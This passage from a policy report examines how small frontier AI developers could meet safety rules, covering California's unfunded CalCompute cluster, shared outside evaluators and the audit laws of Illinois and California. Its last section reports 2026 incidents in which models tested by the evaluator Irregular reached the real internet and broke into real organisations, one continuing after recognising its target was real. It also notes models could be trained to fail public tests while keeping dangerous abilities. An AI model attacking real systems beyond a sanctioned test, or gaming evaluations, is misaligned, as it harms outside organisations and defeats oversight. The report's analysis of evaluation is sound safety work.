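The section takes effect only when the legislature appropriates money for it in a budget or another law. Until then, the consortium does not legally exist, and nobody breaks the law by missing the January deadline. A private donation would not bring the section into effect.

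In spring 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition reported that the legislature had not appropriated any money and that the consortium had no members. The Coalition was already inviting people to apply for nomination.

The 2026-27 budget doesn't seem to have changed this. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026), from late May, has five items for the Government Operations Agency, but none for CalCompute. The committee's summary of the final agreement, *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), doesn't mention the cluster, and neither does the list of the agency's funding in the Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026).

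The California Legislature amended the budget on 1 September through *Assembly Bill No. 113* (2026). The bill's $17 million item for the Government Operations Agency is all earmarked for purposes other than CalCompute, such as leadership programmes and a community foundation. The bill also provides $30 million for quantum technology and deep space research, so legislators were willing to fund some advanced technology.

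Money for CalCompute could still be elsewhere in the state's $351.7 billion budget, most plausibly in the University of California's share. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) includes one-time grants of $15 million for the California Institutes for Science and Innovation and $10 million for a climate research institute, but no grant for CalCompute has come to light. In August, a state register of required reports, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, still listed the framework as due in January and showed no filing. No news of an appropriation or appointment seems to have appeared by December 2026.

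One likely reason the consortium hasn't started is that the state was short of money. The Senate's plan for the year allowed "no new major ongoing commitments", and a computing cluster needs electricity, staff and new chips for as long as it runs. But planning the cluster would cost much less than building it. The 14 members would be paid only their expenses, although they would also need staff and technical advice. The September bill does include money for small items, such as $900,000 for marketing California wine. Cost therefore doesn't fully explain the delay.

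California's public colleges and universities are also planning their own computing projects. CalMatters, a news organisation that covers the state, reported in November 2026 that the community colleges want $21 million next year for a more independent AI network, and that the University of California is considering something similar. About 20 community college districts and university campuses already share AI computing power over a fibre network, with the largest data centre in San Diego.

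These projects could give CalCompute an inexpensive start, since the machines and their operators would already be in place. The projects could also compete with CalCompute for funding. So far they mostly serve students, staff and academic researchers with tools such as in-house chatbots, so start-ups have no obvious way to get access.

### Whether it would help a small developer comply

The California Legislature gave CalCompute two purposes: to foster research and innovation that benefits the public, and to enable "equitable innovation" by widening access to computing. Neither purpose is about compliance with safety rules. The consortium could still design the cluster to help developers comply, but the law leaves nearly all of that to the consortium's judgement.

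| What a small developer would need | What the section provides | Where the consortium could add it |
|---|---|---|
| A right to computing time | Wider access in general, with no mention of start-ups | The process for choosing users |
| Time set aside for safety tests | Nothing specific | The rules for use |
| People who can run those tests | Staff to support and train users | The plans for staffing and cost |
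| A secure place for model weights | Nothing specific | The platform's design and any partnerships |
| Help with its duties under SB 53 | Nothing specific | The rules for use |

CalCompute must advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". That gives the consortium a good reason to recommend computing time for safety tests, but a cluster used entirely for medical research could also fit the description. SB 53 puts developers' duties in the Business and Professions Code, separate from the section on CalCompute, and neither refers to the other. Developers must therefore meet their duties even though the cluster doesn't exist yet, and CalCompute could turn away those that want help doing so.

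The campaign for the cluster hasn't focused on compliance either. In one opinion article on its website, the UC CalCompute Coalition argues that a public cluster is more urgent now that commercial data centres have become military targets. In another, James DeBacco proposes using CalCompute to connect the agencies that deal with military veterans in Los Angeles County's justice system. If these supporters influence the design, public agencies may get priority over start-ups.

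CalCompute could test many frontier models even if it were too small to train one. With 1,000 modern chips, it could run about 800 sets of safety tests a year, assuming each set takes the 11,000 GPU-hours estimated in the previous section. Even if real tests needed ten times as much computing, a cluster of that size could probably serve every small frontier developer in the state and leave most of its time for researchers.

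But few small developers have a legal reason to run those tests, because SB 53's lighter tier doesn't require them to assess catastrophic risk. They must tell staff who manage such risks about their whistleblower rights, but that costs very little. Only large frontier developers can be fined, up to $1 million per violation, for breaking the rules on transparency and incident reports.

The law requires catastrophic risk assessments only from companies with enough revenue to buy their own computing. The small companies that might need CalCompute don't have to do these assessments, so for now its main value to a small frontier developer would be to make voluntary tests cheaper.

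The mismatch could disappear if the legislature extended the heavier duties to smaller companies, a possibility mentioned in SB 53's findings. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must also check that the definition of a large frontier developer still covers "well-resourced" companies. If it recommended counting investors' money as well as revenue, and the legislature agreed, a well-funded start-up with little revenue would have to write a safety framework and assess its models.

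The department's first recommendations are due on the same day as the CalCompute report. The state could therefore receive advice on which smaller companies should have more duties, but none on how to help them.

### The duties came first

Even if legislators funded the consortium in the next regular budget, the cluster would be years away. SB 53 gave the consortium a little over 15 months to produce its report, from the governor's signature in September 2025 to January 2027. If the money arrived in July 2027 and the report took as long, it would be ready in October 2028. Legislators could then pay for construction in the budget that starts in July 2029, three and a half years after the safety duties took effect. They could act faster through a separate bill, but they would also need to change the January 2027 deadline.

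Defenders of SB 53 have a good answer to the complaint that the state imposed duties without support. Small developers owe so little under the law that they don't need a computing cluster to comply, and large developers can pay for their more expensive duties. Delaying the duties until the cluster was ready would have relieved the companies with the most capable models while they waited for help they don't need. Legislatures also commonly make new programmes conditional on funding, because they can't know what the next budget will allow.

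This answer justifies the timing of the duties, but it doesn't make CalCompute a form of compliance support. SB 53 keeps the burden on small developers low through its partial exemption, which has worked from the first day and needed no public money. Because CalCompute doesn't exist, the law isn't proof that a state can regulate frontier AI and help newcomers at the same time.

The order would matter much more if California extended risk assessment to smaller developers. It would be safer to set a fixed date for the new duties and have the state pay for commercial computing until CalCompute was ready. If the duties were instead delayed until CalCompute offered time for safety tests, a budget committee could suspend a safety rule by not funding the cluster. At the €22,000 per model estimated earlier, computing time for ten developers with one model each would cost €220,000, though the developers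 would still have to find and pay the specialists.

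## Shared outside evaluation and audit

Even with free computing time, a small developer needs people who can tell whether its model is dangerous. A company with 60 employees has no work for a virologist or a team of hackers most of the year, so it makes sense for several companies to share these experts by hiring the same outside evaluator. The evaluator designs its tests once and runs them on each company's model.

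Outside review covers two services. An evaluator tests the model, for example to find out whether it could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. An auditor checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own safety plan require. A developer could pass an audit without any outside test of its model, as long as its plan didn't promise one.

### What developers can share

Software is the easiest part of evaluation to share. In 2024 Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free, open-source program for testing models. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them (for example, with a web browser or in several tries), and a scorer that marks the answers. A developer can run a test on its own model without changing any of these parts. Inspect runs the tests and records the results, so a newcomer doesn't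 have to write software to do this, and other organisations have written tests for it that anyone can download.

Large developers use shared tests too. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges in which a model has to break into a computer and find hidden information. It has added newer benchmarks as models have improved.

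Published tests are less useful for the worst dangers. A developer could train its model to fail the questions on a public list without removing the wider dangerous ability. Evaluators also keep their most sensitive biological questions private, because good answers would help an attacker. A small developer can get the general tools for free, but it has to go to an evaluator for some of the most important tests.

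Developers can also share evaluators' experience and audit standards. A biologist who has graded the answers of ten models will grade the eleventh faster. If auditors agree on a standard, they don't have to write a new checklist for every client, and the client doesn't have to pay a lawyer to negotiate its contents.

How much a developer saves depends on how the cost divides between designing a test and running it. If a test costs D to design and R to run on each model, and n developers with one model each split the design cost equally, then:

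cost per developer = D/n + R

As an illustration, D could be €600,000 and R €140,000, which is close to The Future Society's estimate for the outside evaluation of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. A developer on its own would then pay €740,000, while five developers would pay €260,000 each and twenty would pay €170,000 each. Most of the saving comes from the first few partners, and sharing can't bring each developer's cost below R. Developers also have to pay part of D again whenever models outgrow the old tests.

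### One evaluation from contract to report

Suppose the 60-person company from the EU example, which keeps its weights private, asks an evaluator whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

The company and the evaluator first sign an access agreement that sets which version of the model the evaluator will test, how long the testing can last, who may see the results, and whether the evaluator can publish them without the company's permission. The company agrees to provide a version with few safeguards, because the evaluator wants to know what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. The model stays on the company's machines, and the evaluator reaches it through a secure connection.

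The evaluator then decides what to test. It already has a description of the steps an attacker would need to take, questions about each step, and a record of how well human experts and beginners answer them, but it still has to decide whether this model needs extra tests. If the company trained the model on an unusual amount of biological data, the standard questions may be too easy.

Next, the engineers connect the model to the testing software and to any tools it will use. They check that the test environment is sealed off, which matters most when the test involves hacking. They also do elicitation, which means they try to get the model's best performance by rewriting instructions, giving it more time or better tools, and sometimes retraining it. A model can look safe just because the testers set it up badly, so they can't skip this stage even if they have tested fifty other models.

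The software runs the questions and marks the ones with a single right answer. Biologists grade the longer answers, since a plausible set of instructions may contain an error that would ruin the result. The evaluator compares the scores with those of the human groups and with the risk tiers in the company's safety plan. It drafts a report, and the company corrects factual mistakes and asks for the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details. If the company adds a safeguard because of the findings, the evaluator has to repeat some of the tests to see whether the safeguard works.

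| Step | Reusable across developers | Repeated for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | A standard contract | The dates, the versions of the model and any special terms |
| Test design | Attack scenarios, questions and human scores | A check for abilities that the standard tests miss |
| Set-up | Testing software and a sealed environment | Connecting the model and checking that the seal holds |
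| Elicitation | Methods that worked on other models | Nearly all of the work |
| Running and marking | Marking rules and automatic scorers | Computing time and expert reading |
| Interpretation | Comparisons with people and earlier models | A judgement about this model and its safeguards |
| Report | A template | The findings, the company's corrections and any retest |

Sharing helps most with test design, which is also the step a company without specialists would find hardest. Elicitation and interpretation remain in R. Even with outside evaluators, the company's own engineers have to provide the right version of the model, answer questions about it and fix the problems the tests reveal.

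Getting an evaluation report takes longer than the testing itself. The EU's safety and security chapter treats 20 business days as enough for most tests, but negotiating the contract, setting up the model and reviewing the draft take additional time. Four weeks of testing could easily become eight or ten weeks in all. A standard contract might save a small company more time than faster tests would.

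### Who does the testing

Governments, charities and private companies all evaluate models, but they don't all take orders from developers.

| Supplier | Who pays | Whose models it mostly tests | Can a small developer order a test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Those of leading laboratories | No, the institute chooses |
| CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre | The US government | Those of leading American laboratories, and Chinese models that anyone can download | No, the centre chooses |
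| METR, a non-profit | Mainly donors | Those of leading laboratories | It can ask |
| Irregular, a private company | Customers and investors | Those of its customers, who include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Yes, if it can pay and Irregular has time |

Some non-profits specialise further. SecureBio, for example, tests what models know about dangerous biology.

Public institutes don't charge developers for tests, so their tests would be the best form of support for a small firm. But their main job is to inform governments about the most dangerous models, so they have good reason to start with the largest laboratories. METR doesn't charge for its evaluations either, although developers give it free access to their models, and it also has to choose where to spend its staff's time.

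Commercial evaluators negotiate prices privately. The Future Society's estimates are based on assumed fees, so they may not match the prices a developer is quoted. Investors seem to expect demand to grow. ComplexDiscovery reports that the evaluator Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million.

In 2025, CAISI and METR both published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a developer that is small by headcount. DeepSeek had made the models' weights public, so the evaluators didn't need its permission or funding. Such a test can warn the public, but only after release, when the developer can no longer take the model back. DeepSeek also attracted testers because its models were close to the best in the world. A less famous company with private weights would have to persuade an evaluator to take it on, and DeepSeek's case is little evidence of whether it could.

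### Illinois requires audits of the largest developers

Legal requirements will soon create some of the demand for auditors. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, a frontier AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with the frontier AI laws of California and New York and notes that only the Illinois law requires independent audits.

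The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's two tiers and $500 million revenue threshold. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. A developer that passes the threshold later has 90 days before the audit duty begins. The threshold applies to the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that first exceeded it in 2028 would become a large developer on 1 January 2029 and owe audits from 1 April.

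The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It can see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site without taking copies. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

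NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audits are meant to confirm that companies comply "with their own standards". The Act requires a framework to cover certain subjects, such as risk thresholds and the security of unreleased weights, but a developer largely decides how strict to be on each. Audits should therefore detect failures to follow a framework much more reliably than weaknesses in the framework itself.

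Illinois does not require smaller frontier developers to be audited. Their other duties are much like those in California, except that they have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. Under an earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only large developers had to pay for running the scheme, and only they could be fined, by up to $3 million.

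The Illinois law exempts small firms, as California's SB 53 does, but it could still help them indirectly. The published audit reports will show how auditors work and which practices they accept, which small developers can then copy for free. Auditors will also have steady work, so more specialists may enter the field. In the short run, though, small firms that want an outside test may find that specialists are busy with Illinois audits.

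### California sets rules for the evaluators

Governor Newsom signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a status for trusted evaluators, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register. Neither bill requires developers to have their models tested.

Under SB 813 (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), California's Government Operations Agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how it will designate "independent verification organizations". Applicants will have to demonstrate their expertise and describe the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay independent of the companies they assess. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary and flexible.

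A small developer could save time by choosing from evaluators that the state has already screened. Each organisation must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising its standards and methods, and developers could learn from those summaries if they become public. If someone sues the developer over harm from its model, an audit to one of the standards identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, although it doesn't settle the case. That might be very useful to a company that can't afford a long trial.

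The law gives small developers no money or priority, though. Evaluators may charge "reasonable market rates", which small developers may not be able to afford. Start-ups are among the groups that the agency should consult as appropriate, and the working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies, but no seat is reserved for a small company. The bill also had no appropriation. The agency that must carry it out was also supposed to host the unfunded CalCompute consortium, although SB 813, unlike the CalCompute section, can take effect without a budget.

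According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the law would have set up a state commission to publish minimum standards for compliance and advanced standards for safety. Small developers could have read these to learn what an evaluator would look for. The final law focuses instead on deciding who is fit to be an evaluator.

AB 1405 applies more narrowly, to audits of the controls that a developer needs to comply with state law. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts these audits must first register with the same agency. Auditors must send the agency a description of their services, the standards they apply and any certificates they hold, and the agency publishes this information on its website (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Clients get a report on the audit's scope, results and limits, with possible remedies for each deficiency.

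A test of whether a model knows how to make a virus probably isn't an audit of this kind, because it examines the model and not the developer's controls. A small frontier developer in California doesn't have to do a risk assessment under SB 53, so it may never need a registered auditor. If it does, the register will help it compare auditors, but it may pay a little more because auditors must cover the scheme's running costs through annual fees. If those costs were, for illustration, $1 million a year and 20 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 and try to pass it on to clients.

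One of AB 1405's independence rules bars auditors from evaluating their own work, so a firm that helped design a developer's safety process can't later audit it. This will be harder on small clients. A small company that relies on consultants would have to find and pay two firms, while a large laboratory has its own staff to design the process and needs only the auditor. The rule is still sensible, because an auditor that found fault with its own advice would have to admit a mistake to a paying client.

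MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who sees the California laws as the first step towards audit requirements and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". If further mandates follow, California will have started to vet auditors before it requires anyone to hire them. In Illinois, by contrast, audits start a year before California's register must open, with no official list of qualified auditors.

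### Auditors depend on the companies they audit

All three laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, with rules meant to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Illinois and SB 813 forbid payments that depend on the result, and Illinois also bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. AB 1405 prohibits any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement, but does not count reasonable pay by itself as such a relationship.

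These rules don't stop a client from paying an evaluator in full and then refusing to rehire it because it reported a serious failure. How much pressure this puts on the evaluator depends on how much of its income comes from that client. If an evaluator earns €5 million a year, a laboratory that pays €2 million provides 40% of its income, while a small developer that pays €140,000 provides less than 3%, which the evaluator can afford to lose. An evaluator with many small clients may therefore be more independent than one that relies on a few large ones, which is a reason for sharing evaluators apart from cost.

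Job offers from clients create a similar problem. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job only while they are working on the audit, so they could join the client a week after finishing it. A longer ban would make audits more trustworthy but could put off specialists, who often move between evaluators and laboratories.

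Pooled fees would make auditors more independent of the developers they audit. Developers would pay into a common fund and a regulator would assign the auditor, so a company couldn't punish an auditor for an unfavorable report. If contributions were proportional to revenue, evaluation would also be cheap for small firms. For example, if evaluations cost €2 million a year and the developers in the fund had combined revenue of €40 billion, a company with revenue of €20 million would pay €1,000 a year.

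Large developers would object, correctly, that they were paying to test their competitors' models. They would also benefit, because a disaster at a small firm would probably lead to stricter rules for the whole industry. Illinois's earlier text, which split the state's own costs among large developers, suggests that legislators are willing to consider such levies, at least for administration. Another risk is that a regulator might assign auditors who lack the right expertise, such as accountants to judge a virology test.

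### Too few evaluators, and large laboratories at the front of the queue

An evaluator with two teams that each need eight weeks per model can do 13 evaluations a year. If three large laboratories release four models each and book early, they take 12 of the 13 places. A small developer whose training run finishes late may miss the last place, and unlike a large laboratory it can't keep a standing contract just in case.

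Evaluators have good reasons besides the fee to prefer a large developer. The large developer's model is likely to be more capable, more people will use it, and the evaluator may learn more from access to it. Testing that model first is often in the public interest too. It becomes a problem when a small developer's model is nearly as dangerous and the developer either waits months for an outside test or releases without one, which the EU's Code permits in some cases if no qualified evaluator is available.

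A government could use public funding to reserve evaluation places for small developers. Six evaluations a year at €140,000 each would cost €840,000. Five specialists at €120,000 each would cost €600,000, so the contract could roughly support an extra team. At eight weeks per evaluation, the team would be busy for 48 weeks. The contract should be guaranteed because an evaluator can't train a new team if it gets only occasional orders. Giving developers vouchers instead might do little at first except raise prices, since the number of specialists would stay the same.

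Accreditation can shorten or lengthen the queue for evaluators. Small developers may trust a new evaluator more readily if the state has checked it, which would spread the work among more evaluators. But strict criteria would exclude some, and applying takes staff time that a new evaluator might not have. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting several of its requirements if they follow their own profession's rules. That should bring many more people into auditing, but they will be better at checking whether a developer followed its procedures than at testing whether its model can hack a power station.

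### One contractor's mistake affected several laboratories

Disclosures in the summer of 2026 made the risk of relying on the same evaluator obvious. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had reached the internet during or through tests run with the evaluator Irregular and then got into the systems of real organisations.

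The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, and Anthropic had told them in its instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the internet was available, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. In most cases the models mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. One continued its attack after recognising that its target was real, while another stopped.

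Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic's, compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. OpenAI's case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Irregular said that the cause wasn't "a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no open issues. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular also lists Google as a customer.

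Outsiders have found it hard to learn the extent of the problem. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that an Irregular spokesperson declined to discuss other clients in detail because the investigation was continuing. Irregular later published its main findings, but The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that they added nothing to the earlier disclosures and didn't give the total number of incidents.

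Sharing an evaluator makes failures happen together, though not necessarily more often. Suppose any test set-up has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If ten developers each use a separate one, there is a 40% chance that at least one has a fault, but almost no chance that all ten do. If they share one set-up, the chance of a fault is only 5%, but it would affect all ten. Either way, an average of 0.5 developers are affected per year. A shared evaluator can lower that average by spending some of the savings on checking its own systems, since one good engineer's work would protect all ten clients.

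If a shared biology test omits an important step and nobody notices, every developer that relies on it will underestimate the same danger. Using a second evaluator for a sample of tests would catch some of these gaps but reduce the savings from sharing.

A developer that hires a specialist still has to supervise it. Anthropic writes that both companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs during the tests and reviewing the records more thoroughly. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. It now plans stricter checks on its vendors and has discussed an independent review with METR.

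A 60-person company would find each of these responses harder. It may have nobody to search a hundred thousand test runs, and if its only evaluator has to stop work, it may have to postpone its release. It could also face claims from organisations its model attacked. Evaluators could reduce the burden by giving every client the same short checklist before a test, with proof that the environment is closed and a clear list of the systems the model is allowed to attack.

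Accreditation would help if it covered the safety of the tests as well as the skill of the testers. Under SB 813, California must consider lapses in cybersecurity when it decides how to suspend or remove an evaluator. But designation is voluntary, and a company that only supplies test environments may fall outside AB 1405. Neither law requires an evaluator that discovers a fault to warn its other clients. Requiring a warning within a day or two would add very little burden, and small developers would benefit most because they are the least likely to find the fault themselves.
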